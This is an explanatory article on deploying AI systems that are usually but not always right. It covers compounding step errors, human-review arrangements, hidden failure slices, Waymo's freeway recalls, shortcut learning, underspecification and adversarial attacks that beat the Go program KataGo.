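# Deploying narrow AI systems with imperfect success rates: edge cases, acceptance thresholds and oversight

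## What it means to deploy a system that is usually right

A narrow AI system is one that an organisation deploys for a single bounded task, such as reading insurance claims, screening X-rays or driving a taxi in one city. The definition depends only on the task, so it covers both a small classifier that only reads one hospital's scans and a large general-purpose language model that a firm uses only to sort its post. Hardly any of these systems gets every case right, so whoever deploys one has to plan for errors, usually without knowing in advance which cases it will get wrong.

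The success rate is the share of cases the system handles correctly, and it means little until someone has defined "correctly". For a system that processes insurance claims, it might mean that the payment matches what an experienced adjuster would have paid, or merely that the customer did not complain. An edge case is an unusual input or situation, often one that the training and test data cover poorly, such as a claim form in two languages or a road closed an hour ago by a burst water main.

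A detection system can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a false alarm, such as flagging a healthy scan, and a false negative is a failure to detect something that is present. A single success rate combines the two, though one may do far more harm than the other. The rate can also be misleadingly high. If 3% of claims are fraudulent, a fraud detector that never flags anything is right 97% of the time but catches no fraud.

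The comparator is whatever the deployer measures the system against, such as average human workers or the firm's current process. A system that gets 97% of cases right is better than clerks who get 95% right but worse than clerks who get 99% right.

The calculations from here on use an invented insurer. Its system processes 10,000 claims a day and handles 97% of them correctly, so it makes 300 errors a day. An uncorrected error costs $50 on average, and a human review of one claim costs $2. If the insurer leaves the errors alone, they cost it $15,000 a day. If it reviews every claim, it spends $20,000 a day on reviews, plus the cost of any errors the reviewers miss. Reviewing every claim is therefore more expensive here, even though one error costs 25 times as much as one review. If each error cost $500 instead, leaving them alone would cost $150,000 a day, and reviewing every claim would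 be cheaper.

### Errors over many steps

The insurer's 97% applies to whole claims, but many systems do their one job in a series of steps, and a high score per step can mislead. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the system gets each step right 99% of the time. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.99 to the power 20, or about 0.82, so nearly one task in five contains an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that at 69 steps, the chance of finishing without an error falls below one half.

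If a system has probability p of getting each step right, its success rate falls to s on tasks of ln(s)/ln(p) steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) concludes from this that once accuracy per step is high, a small further gain makes much longer tasks feasible. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% increases the task length at which the system succeeds half the time from 69 steps to about 693. If each of the insurer's claims takes five steps, each step has to succeed about 99.4% of the time for the system to handle 97% of claims correctly.

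All of this assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that each has the same chance of success whatever happened before it, and that nothing repairs a mistake along the way. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) defends this assumption for AI agents, programs that carry out a task through a chain of actions. It proposes that an agent fails at a roughly constant rate as a task gets longer. The agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%, and it would succeed a quarter of the time on tasks twice that long. The paper calls its evidence merely suggestive and offers the model partly as a baseline for measuring departures from it.

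*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models on tasks of four lengths. Average success was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium ones, 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on very long ones. If a task four times as long as a short one were equivalent to four independent short tasks, the short-task average would predict about 34% success (slightly more if calculated model by model). The models as a group did better than that, but Qwen3 30B did worse, with 22.2% against a prediction of 33.0%. The paper attributes such shortfalls to agents' tendency to persist in a wrong move once they have made it.

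*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also found that average accuracy per step fell over long runs, from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, and that agents rarely recovered after a first error. Task difficulty may explain some of this pattern, because hard tasks produce both early and late errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* raises this concern about the observational studies, but it also cites an experiment whose result is harder to attribute to task difficulty. When researchers planted wrong answers in a model's earlier output, its later accuracy dropped.

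*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of this research, concludes that multiplying per-step success rates, as if errors were independent, is a useful null model but not a confirmed law. Outcomes tend to be either fine or badly derailed, as one would expect when errors cluster. For a given average accuracy per step, clustering leaves more runs free of errors and makes the failed runs worse. The multiplication therefore gives a reasonable first estimate of how often a long task will fail, but a deployer has to examine some of the failures to learn how bad they are.

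### Why anyone deploys a system that errs

This many errors can be acceptable only because the alternative is rarely perfect. If the insurer's clerks got 95% of claims right before the system arrived, errors have fallen from 500 a day to 300.

Sometimes, without an imperfect system, the work would be done slowly or not at all. Amazon's Just Walk Out uses cameras and shelf sensors to work out which shopper took which item, then charges the shopper without a till. In a company post, Amazon (2024) says shops buy it to serve more customers at busy times and to stay open at night without staff, for example for hospital workers on the late shift. The first such shop at Lumen Field, a stadium in Seattle, reportedly had 85% more transactions per game. Amazon chose this example to promote its own product, but shorter queues could plausibly increase sales, since some fans might otherwise have bought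 nothing rather than miss part of the game.

It also matters whether anyone can undo the error. A shop can refund a wrong grocery charge, and the insurer can pay a wrongly refused claim a fortnight late, but a robotaxi's operator cannot undo a collision. This difference alone can make it sensible to deploy one system and reckless to deploy another with the same success rate.

The case for deployment can also turn out to be wrong. Ford gradually brought in automated systems to replace the long-serving engineers who inspected its vehicles. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) recounts how the company put 350 experienced engineers back to work on quality in June 2026. Charles Poon, the vice president in charge of vehicle hardware engineering, said Ford had mistakenly thought that AI and the company's design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product. The same week,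 Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in a J.D. Power study of new-car quality, though a single ranking cannot show how much the engineers contributed to that result.

### Four ways to divide the work

Deployers commonly choose among four arrangements, which differ in when a person looks at a case, if anyone does.

In the most cautious deployments, the system advises and a person decides. At Duke Energy, an American utility, AI agents coordinate the engineering simulations used to plan the electrical grid, and engineers review the results and make the decisions. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) gives this example and warns that most published results of this kind come from vendors or from the companies themselves.

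Alternatively, the system produces the finished work and a person approves each output before it takes effect. DBS Bank comes close to this. According to Lorica, it uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, the documents that support a lending decision, and people remain responsible for the final analysis. For the insurer, approving each output is the $20,000-a-day policy. The value of approval depends on whether the approvers actually check the work, because people tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it (automation bias).

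In a cheaper arrangement, probably the one most people picture when they hear "human in the loop", the system decides the ordinary cases and passes the exceptions to people. Passing a case on is called escalation, and the share of cases the system decides alone is its coverage. According to Illingworth, IBM has an AI agent for human-resources questions that answers 94% of the queries it gets, leaving 6% for someone else. The 94% is coverage and does not measure how many of the answers were right. A deployer usually decides what to escalate by setting a release threshold, a score above which an output goes out without review. If the insurer escalated 1,000 claims a day, it would spend $2,000 on reviews, and whether that was worth the money would depend on how many of the 300 errors were among those claims.

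Finally, the system may make every decision alone while people audit a sample afterwards. An audit of 200 random claims would cost the insurer $400 a day and find about six errors. The other 294 would go uncorrected, but the insurer could estimate the total number of errors and notice if it began to rise.

Real deployments mix automatic output, escalation and auditing. In *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech* (Del Rey, 2024), a Fortune interview, Dilip Kumar, an Amazon vice president who helped invent the technology, said that most receipts go out automatically. When the system's confidence in what a shopper took falls below a threshold, a person may verify it, which is escalation. People also check a small sample of videos for accuracy because, Kumar said, the system that generates the output cannot audit itself.

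### Just Walk Out and the human work behind it

The interview took place because Amazon had just announced that it was removing Just Walk Out from the 28 Amazon Fresh and two Whole Foods grocery stores in the United States that used it. Around the same time, many articles repeated a press report that people had been involved in 700 of every 1,000 Just Walk Out sessions in 2022. They took this to mean that the stores had never really been automated and that remote workers were watching shoppers on video and ringing up their groceries.

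When Del Rey asked whether the figure was true, Kumar answered, "I don't know if it was 700, that sounds high". Kumar said Amazon had labelled a significant portion of the early transactions in its large stores to train the algorithms, but not while the system was producing the receipt. People reviewed only a small share of receipts, and Kumar declined to say how small. In its own post, Amazon called the reports erroneous and said that its staff label shopping data, as the makers of most AI systems do, but do not watch live video to generate receipts.

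The report and the reply may both be accurate, because they may be counting different things. "Involved in a session" can cover both a worker who labels a video a week later to improve the next version of the system and a worker who settles a doubtful receipt before the shopper gets it. Amazon denies that live watching produced the receipts, and the 700 figure alone is not enough to disprove this. But Kumar confirmed that people check some receipts before they go out, and Amazon has not published the share, so it is unclear how automated the shops were.

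Anyone judging a claim of automation should ask what share of cases people review before the output is used, separately from the labelling and the audits, because that share affects both the cost and the success rate. Suppose people review 7,000 of the insurer's 10,000 daily claims before payment. At $2 each, that is $14,000 a day in labour. If the insurer then advertises 97% accuracy, that figure describes the system and its reviewers together, and the system alone might be much less accurate.

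The shops' later history is weak evidence for or against the technology. Kumar said Amazon withdrew Just Walk Out from big grocery stores because people doing a large weekly shop want to see a running total and their coupons, which a smart trolley can show them. An Amazon spokesman added that planned changes to store layouts and product selection would have required significant retraining of the system. Fortune (2026) reported in January on the end of Amazon's 14 Go stores, where the technology began. By then, Amazon said, the technology was running in over 360 locations owned by other companies, up from about 140 in 2024.

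### How much firms let AI do without review

In June, July and August 2026, the technology news outlet VentureBeat surveyed businesses about AI agents, asking whether they let changes reach production, the live systems that customers and staff use, after automated tests alone, with no human review. *The agent evaluation gap* (VentureBeat, 2026) reports that in June, 34% of 157 enterprises already allowed this for low-risk agents and another 33% were building towards it within a year, a combined 66% after rounding. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) gives a combined share of 75% for July and 56% for August, when 32% already allowed unreviewed changes and 24% were building towards them. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% in July to 42% in August.

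The rise and later sharp fall in these numbers may reflect differences between the surveys rather than changes in firms' confidence. The July and August waves drew on separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and 53% of August's 140 respondents had the final say on buying AI, against 44% in July. Plumb notes that the share also fell among those final decision-makers, from 88% to 61%, so the change in job titles cannot fully explain the drop, though other differences between the groups could. June is even harder to compare because its figure appears to include every respondent, whereas the July and August percentages leave out firms that deploy no autonomous agents. Counting every respondent, August's figure is 47%. The question also concerns changes to software, so it is at best indirect evidence about firms that let AI settle individual claims.

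The surveys are more informative about how much firms trust their own tests. In June, only 5% said they fully trusted automated evaluation, and half said that in the past year they had released an agent or language-model feature that passed internal tests and then failed a customer. In August, 61% of firms that test before deployment reported such a failure.

Other surveys also find considerable autonomy but little confidence in it. In a July 2025 Harvard Business Review Analytic Services survey of 603 business and technology leaders, sponsored by two vendors of automation and cloud services, only 6% fully trusted AI agents with core business processes, while 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks (Fortune, 2025). In a larger and newer survey of 3,600 decision-makers, over half said their AI can act on its own, and 87% reported a gap in how they approve and control what it does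 (Pogorelec, 2026).

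## Finding where the failures concentrate

VentureBeat's surveys found that systems often pass internal tests and then fail customers. One common reason is that errors are not spread evenly. A system can do well on average, and on any test with a typical mix of cases, but badly on one slice, meaning a group of cases that share a feature, such as a document type or road situation.

Suppose that 2% of the insurer's claims come with a handwritten repair estimate, and that the system handles only 60% of these correctly.

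| Claims | Number a day | Errors a day | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a handwritten estimate | 200 | 80 | 60% |
| All others | 9,800 | 220 | 97.8% |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 | 97% |

The handwritten estimates account for 2% of the claims and 27% of the errors, which can't be seen from the overall success rate of 97%. If the success rate on handwritten estimates fell from 60% to 40%, there would be 40 more errors a day, but the overall rate would only drop to 96.6%.

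A random audit is unlikely to expose the problem either. A sample of 200 claims contains about four with handwritten estimates, and there is a 13% chance that the system got all four right. An auditor who finds one or two errors among the four has little reason to suspect the handwriting. But if the insurer samples 100 handwritten claims, at a cost of $200, it will probably measure a success rate between 50% and 70%, which is far too low to be due to chance.

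Reviewing every claim was not worth the cost, but knowing about the slice makes it possible to review only the 200 handwritten claims. This costs $400 a day, while the 80 errors in those claims cost $4,000, so the review saves money if it catches more than eight of them.

### Why errors cluster

The handwritten estimates are a rare subgroup, so a model trained on past claims has few examples of them to learn from. If its training rewards the total number of correct answers, getting them right adds little to the reward.

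The best-known demonstration comes from medical imaging. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020) studied labels that cover several subgroups that differ in ways that matter to patients. A model can do much worse on some of these subgroups while the overall score conceals it, a problem they called hidden stratification. One of their models looked for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Its overall AUC, the chance that it gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, was 0.87 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and 0.77 for patients without one.

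Patients with a drain have already had treatment, so the model performed worst on untreated patients, for whom an alert would have been most useful. It had probably learned partly to detect the drain, an example of shortcut learning. Across several datasets, the researchers found relative differences in performance of over 20% on clinically important subgroups. The subgroups prone to poor performance were rare, poorly labelled, visually subtle or associated with a misleading feature such as the drain. Today's models are much stronger than those of 2020, but test results for a broad label can hide poor performance on a subgroup in any system.

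Errors also concentrate where the inputs have changed since the system was trained or tested, a change called distribution shift. If a chain of garages started sending the insurer phone photographs of its invoices instead of PDF files, and the success rate on its 200 daily claims dropped from 97.8% to 80%, errors on those claims would rise from about four a day to 40. The overall success rate would again fall only to 96.6%, and a test set built from last year's claims would contain none of the photographs.

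A system may also handle each of several unusual conditions but fail when they occur together. Combinations are hard to test because there are many of them and each is rare. If the insurer lists 20 unusual features, each present in 5% of claims and independent of the others, there are 190 possible pairs, and any one pair appears in about 25 claims a day. There are 1,140 possible sets of three, and any one set appears about once a day. A test set of 1,000 random claims would contain two or three examples of a given pair and most likely none of a given set of three.

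In May 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, told NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, about a fault that may be of this kind. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo might slow down but not stop when it detected a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross. As Waymo described it, the defect arose only on higher-speed roads.

Other cases are hard because experts disagree about the answer. When a roof leaks after a storm, one adjuster may blame the wind and another may blame twenty years of wear. If two experienced adjusters disagree on 20% of such claims, a system that always matched the first would score 100% against the first adjuster's answers and 80% against the second's. Part of the measured error rate on these claims therefore comes from disagreement among people, which a better model cannot remove. The insurer can measure that part by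 having two adjusters judge the same sample independently. If they often disagree, the insurer may need to write a clearer rule before it tries to improve the system.

Finally, a person or a temporary rule sometimes overrides the normal rule. After a flood, the insurer's managers might tell staff to pay claims from one county without the usual photographs for a month. A system that keeps asking for photographs is then applying a rule that is right only in other months. This happens often on the road, when cones close a lane or an officer waves cars through a red light. These cases are difficult because the evidence the system normally relies on, such as the lane markings or the traffic light, now points to the wrong action. School buses create a similar problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers Waymos that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while the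 bus's red lights were still flashing.

### Waymo's closed lanes and police signals

Waymo's cars had driven on California highways for years before the company offered freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The cars still failed repeatedly at road closures the following spring. Waymo gave the dates of these failures in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles.

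On 11 April a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a pre-planned construction zone, and on 19 April this happened five more times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had operational measures in place, including better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes with active construction by driving between the cones that marked the closure. Waymo attributed this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

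The company restricted freeway driving again, and on 8 June its Safety Board decided on a recall, carried out as a software update. The new software recognized construction zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected a possible zone. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote staff give more help to cars that entered them. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and all its driverless vehicles had the update by 29 June.

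*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from a later filing that eight closed-lane incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", as the same filing puts it in a passage quoted by *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). The update did not prevent three more incidents, which Rivers reports on 9 November, when cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed for construction.

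These counts leave out the closures that Waymo's cars handled correctly, so they do not give a failure rate. They do show how strongly failures can cluster in time. Of the 13 entries Waymo dated in April and May, 12 were from just two days. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so a fleet's errors are much less independent than those of a similar number of human drivers.

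The sequence also suggests why repairs can fall short. In April the cars missed signs on ramps, and in May they drove between cones, so "freeway closures" covered at least two slices, and measures aimed at one could leave the other unfixed. That is a weaker excuse for the entries on 9 November, which involved cones, as in May. Neither the June update nor the one on 6 November had fully fixed a failure that Waymo already knew about.

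Around 10 November, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were conducting a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across every lane to hold traffic back while crews clear debris or a crash further on. Hogan had never heard of traffic breaks before encountering one, but slowed down and stayed behind the police car, as almost any driver would. Rivers writes that the Waymo moved briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

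On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered Waymo to keep its cars off the state's freeways. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that the DMV called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering active construction zones where people were working. The DMV said the latest entry came despite earlier restrictions and corrective action. Before Waymo can return, it must give the DMV sufficient evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. Waymo also restricted freeway driving in its other markets but, according to Paoletto, planned to continue highway tests with a trained specialist in the car.

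Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA on 19 November. Rivers reports that each appears to cover Waymo's whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles, including those with the newer sixth-generation driving system. The June recall covered only the fifth generation. One of the November recalls concerns closed freeway lanes. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

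The other recall concerns intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that in the collision that led to the recall, a Waymo followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily obstructed the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals, so the car may have treated the instruction as over once the officer was out of view. If so, it could obey a hand signal, and failed only when instructions came from an unusual source and its line of sight was blocked. Waymo finished the update for this fault on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

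Waymo replied that the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. A spokesperson called the recalls "standard steps" in validating and refining the technology, and the company says its cars have far fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. This may well be true, but a car with a low overall crash rate can still have a serious fault in a rare situation, and the DMV was concerned with one such situation. Eleven closed-lane entries without a collision are also too few to show that such entries are safe. Even if one entry in five led to a collision, there would be about a 9% chance of seeing none in 11.

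### Searching for slices automatically

Waymo's engineers could see without an algorithm that construction zones were a problem. Failure patterns in other systems are less obvious. The insurer can sort its errors by document type only if it records the type, and its staff may not have thought to record whether an estimate was handwritten.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described three ways to look for hidden subgroups. Experts can list subgroups in advance and label the test cases, though they will find only the subgroups they think of. Reviewers can look for patterns in the errors, but this works only if they notice what the errors have in common. An algorithm can also group the cases, an approach that has grown into a family of techniques called slice discovery.

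Many of these techniques start from embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to inputs so that similar inputs get similar numbers. They then search for groups of nearby inputs with unusually many errors. *Domino* (2022), an influential early method, groups images jointly by their embeddings, their correct labels and the model's predictions. It then uses a second model, trained on images paired with text, to suggest a phrase describing each group. On a benchmark of 1,235 known slices, all with examples in the data, it found 36%, which was 12 percentage points better than earlier methods.

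A group of examples with many errors isn't much use if a person can't name what its members have in common. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) addresses this by measuring how close together a group's members lie within the overall shape of the data. Its algorithm then searches for compact groups with many errors, without requiring anyone to label possible groups beforehand.

*LADDER* (2025) uses language instead of clustering. For a medical model, it compares sentences from radiology reports that go with correctly classified images and sentences that go with misclassified ones. A large language model turns the differences into hypotheses, for example that the system does worse when there is no chest drain, and the method checks each hypothesis against the system's accuracy on images with and without the feature. It rediscovered the chest-drain problem in a pneumothorax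 classifier. In experiments on six datasets of everyday and medical images, it was better than earlier methods at finding such biases. For the insurer, adjusters' notes could replace the radiology reports.

People still have to interpret the results. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), 15 users looked at slices from two leading algorithms and guessed where an object-detection model was failing. The algorithms helped somewhat compared with a naive baseline, but users often struggled to work out what the images in a slice had in common. The study is small and predates methods that describe slices in words, which may have made this step easier.

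An extensive search will also produce false alarms. Suppose the insurer's system is 97% accurate on every kind of claim, and an algorithm examines 500 slices of 50 claims each. About eight slices will contain five or more errors by chance, so the system will appear to be at most 90% accurate on them. Before concluding that the system is weak on a slice, the insurer should therefore test it on new claims from that slice. If 50 new claims also contain five errors, chance is a much less likely explanation.

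The most serious limitation is that an algorithm can group only the cases it has. If the logs contain no traffic breaks, it cannot find a cluster of them. It may also miss a slice that is present, either because the embeddings do not capture the relevant feature or because nobody has checked the outputs and recorded the errors. *HiBug2* (2025) describes each image by a set of attributes, searches combinations of them for high error rates, and predicts further error slices that the validation data do not contain. This could help a deployer anticipate an untested combination of known conditions, such as a handwritten estimate in Portuguese, but not a condition that nobody has described.

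### Estimating what has not turned up yet

A deployer can estimate how often types of case it has never seen will arrive, even though it cannot list them. The method is called the Good-Turing estimate, after the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, and Alan Turing, whom Good credited with the idea. Ecologists use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a species they have not yet recorded.

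Suppose the insurer's staff have logged 1,000 exceptions (cases the system could not handle normally) and sorted them by type. If 120 types appear exactly once, the estimated chance that the next exception will be of a new type is 120/1,000, or 12%. In general, the estimate is N₁/N, where N is the number of logged exceptions and N₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once.

This works because the next exception is in nearly the same position as one drawn at random from the log. If staff removed a random exception and compared it with the other 999, there would be a 12% chance that its type appeared nowhere among them. They will compare the next real exception with 1,000 earlier ones instead of 999, so its chance of being a new type is also about 12%.

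The estimate has an approximate standard error of √(N₁ + 2N₂)/N, where N₂ is the number of types that appear exactly twice. If 60 types appear twice, this is √240/1,000, or about 1.5 percentage points, and a reasonable range for the estimate is 9% to 15%. If the insurer logs 100 exceptions a day, it should expect roughly 12 of them to be of types it has never seen, at least at first. The insurer therefore has a strong reason to keep people available who can deal with unfamiliar claims, however well the system scores on familiar ones.

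The result depends on how finely staff divide the types. They will find more types with a single entry if they file disputes over burst pipes, leaking roofs and overflowing baths separately than if they file them all under water damage. They should therefore settle the categories before they count, and keep them fixed when they compare one month with the next.

The method also assumes that exceptions arrive independently and that the mix of cases does not change. Waymo's seven entries on 18 May show how the first assumption can fail. If they were counted as seven separate exceptions, a situation that arose on one day would look like a familiar type, and the estimate for new types would be too low. Counting one exception per event is safer. If the mix changes, for example because of a new insurance product, far more new types can appear than an estimate from the old log would suggest.

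The 12% estimate also doesn't measure harm, and it applies only to the kinds of exceptions that people catch. A new type of exception might be a harmless oddity on a form or a $100,000 fraud. If the system is confident but settles a claim wrongly, the error may never enter the log.

### A procedure for finding failures

The search can begin before the system has processed any cases, by asking the people who do the work now. The insurer would ask its adjusters which claims take longest, which ones they argue about and when they ignore the usual rule. The staff who deal with garages may know months ahead that a garage is going to change its invoices. Each mechanism described above suggests a question to ask, and the one about ignoring the usual rule is especially useful because experienced people make exceptions without thinking of them as exceptions.

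Hogan's article contains a short list of this kind for robotaxis. What if the car loses sight of the person directing traffic? What if that person is not a police officer, or the diversion leads onto a highway where the car is not allowed to drive? Hogan wrote the list after the recall, but a traffic officer could probably have supplied the same questions years earlier.

Once the hazards are listed, the insurer can stratify its logs by dividing past claims into groups based on features such as document type, language, value and date. It then checks a fixed number from each group, say 100, so that rare groups get as much attention as common ones. This sample doesn't reflect the ordinary mix of claims, so the insurer has to weight each group's success rate by its true share of claims to get the overall rate. In the running example, the overall rate is 0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 97.8%, or about 97%.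 A second adjuster should judge the same claims in groups where adjusters tend to disagree.

An automated search comes next, because it may find features that nobody listed. The insurer should run the search on claims whose correct outcome it knows, have an adjuster review the worst slices and describe each one plainly, and then confirm them on fresh claims. A slice that no one can describe is hard to act on, though it may be worth rechecking when more data are available.

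Each confirmed slice and each serious hazard then needs a targeted test. The insurer can collect real examples from its archives or create new ones, such as by having staff copy typed estimates by hand. Created cases are cheaper and can cover situations that have not happened yet, but they may be easier than real ones, since a clerk at a desk writes more neatly than a mechanic in a hurry. It also helps to vary one condition at a time. A test of hand signals might keep the officer in view throughout, then hide the officer behind a passing van for one second, then for five, to find when the car stops following the signals.

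Teams should keep running these tests after a repair and withhold some of the cases from the engineers doing the repair. Otherwise they may fix the examples and leave the wider fault in place. Waymo's experience with cones suggests also testing similar situations, such as cones spaced differently, a closure with no signs, or a closed lane beside another hazard the car is trying to avoid.

Some situations will remain untested because nobody has examples or there are too many combinations to test. The insurer should record these, along with how the system will handle each one and who made that decision. An entry might read: "Estimates in languages other than English and Spanish: 11 examples, too few to judge, send all to an adjuster." The record should also include the latest Good-Turing estimate, as a reminder that the list of known gaps is incomplete.

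## What a high score does and does not show about understanding

How a system performs in untested situations depends on why it gets the tested cases right. Suppose the insurer's system refuses flood claims because the policy excludes flood damage. It will probably refuse the next one too, whatever the form looks like. If it instead refuses them because past flood claims all came on a blue form, it will make mistakes when the form changes. Its score on last year's claims would be the same either way.

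For a deployer's purposes, a system understands a task to the extent that it relies on the features and rules that make an answer right, so that its success carries over to new cases. Philosophers dispute whether understanding requires more than this. John Searle argued in 1980 that someone could follow rules for manipulating Chinese symbols well enough to pass for a speaker without understanding any Chinese. Others hold that understanding requires the ability to explain an answer, or conscious experience. The insurer does not need to settle this dispute, because a system that applied the right rules to every new claim would pay correctly even if it lacked understanding in one of these other senses.

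### Right answers from the wrong cue

In shortcut learning, a system relies on a cue that accompanies the right answer in its data but not everywhere the system will be used. The chest drain that helped a model spot collapsed lungs was one such cue. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many problems of modern neural networks are symptoms of shortcut learning, which may also be common in people and animals.

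Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured the effect in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a hospital network in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images showed signs of pneumonia, compared with about 1% at each of the other two. A neural network could tell Mount Sinai's images from the NIH's more than 99.9% of the time, so a model could easily use the hospital as a cue. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH data.

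A model trained on both sites reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from them, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Different patients or machines could explain the drop, so the researchers also varied how strongly the site predicted pneumonia. When they sampled the training images so that pneumonia was equally common at both sites, the model did about as well in Indiana as on its home test. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one site as at the other, the model's home score rose but its Indiana score did not. A deployer who chose between these models by their home scores would have picked the one that relied more on which site an image came from.

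Models are especially likely to rely on traces of expert judgement in their training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they already suspected. An insurer's archive contains similar traces. If adjusters ask for extra photographs whenever a claim looks suspicious, refused claims will have more photographs than paid ones, and a system trained on the archive may learn to refuse claims with many photographs. If that system then processes claims before any adjuster sees them, suspicious claims will arrive without the extra photographs, and the system will refuse honest customers who photograph everything.

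### Equal scores, different behaviour

Sometimes a model can learn the wrong cue even though the data do not favour it. A training process is underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on test cases resembling the training data but behave differently on other cases.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic, in which β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is how long that person stays infectious. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. If the measured rate is 0.3 a day, β = 0.5 with D = 5 days fits as well as β = 0.35 with D = 20 days, and more data from the early weeks would not distinguish them. But the model predicts that about 23% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and about 58% in the second.

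The same thing happens in neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the arbitrary starting point of training. The classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the ordinary images was of little use in predicting its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

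They found a similar divergence in ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease in retinal scans. The models performed similarly on the full test set, but their AUCs varied more on scans from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. That comparison rests on only 287 scans. A study of 1,000 genetic predictors of eye pressure gives stronger reason to doubt that choosing the top scorer would solve the problem. Performance on a British test group had a rank correlation of only 0.135 with performance on a non-British one.

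These models are old, but the problem also appeared in a larger and much more accurate image model. The problem matters most to the insurer when a supplier retrains the system, because the new version may score 97%, like the old one, and still handle phone photographs of invoices quite differently.

### A superhuman Go program that amateurs' tactics can beat

KataGo is an open-source program that plays Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones, far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program by playing it repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capture it. The attacker won over 97% of games even when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move, more than KataGo needs to outplay the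 best humans.

The attacker loses to human amateurs, so its victory over KataGo shows a specific weakness that a person of modest ability can see and avoid. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the attack from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

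So far, whether the weakness can be fixed depends on the attacker. After KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training, the original attacker almost never won. But in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained the attacker further and beat the repaired program again. They also tried nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the design behind most language models. The table gives the results at 65,536 search positions a move, a setting that favours the defender. Its first figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the research institute FAR.AI's account of the work.

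| Defence | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 27% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

More search made KataGo's December 2023 version harder to beat, cutting one attacker's win rate from 65% when KataGo searched only 4,096 positions to 27% when it searched more. The defences also increased the compute needed to find new attacks. Still, a program that is superhuman on average should not lose a quarter of its games, let alone three quarters, to opponents this weak.

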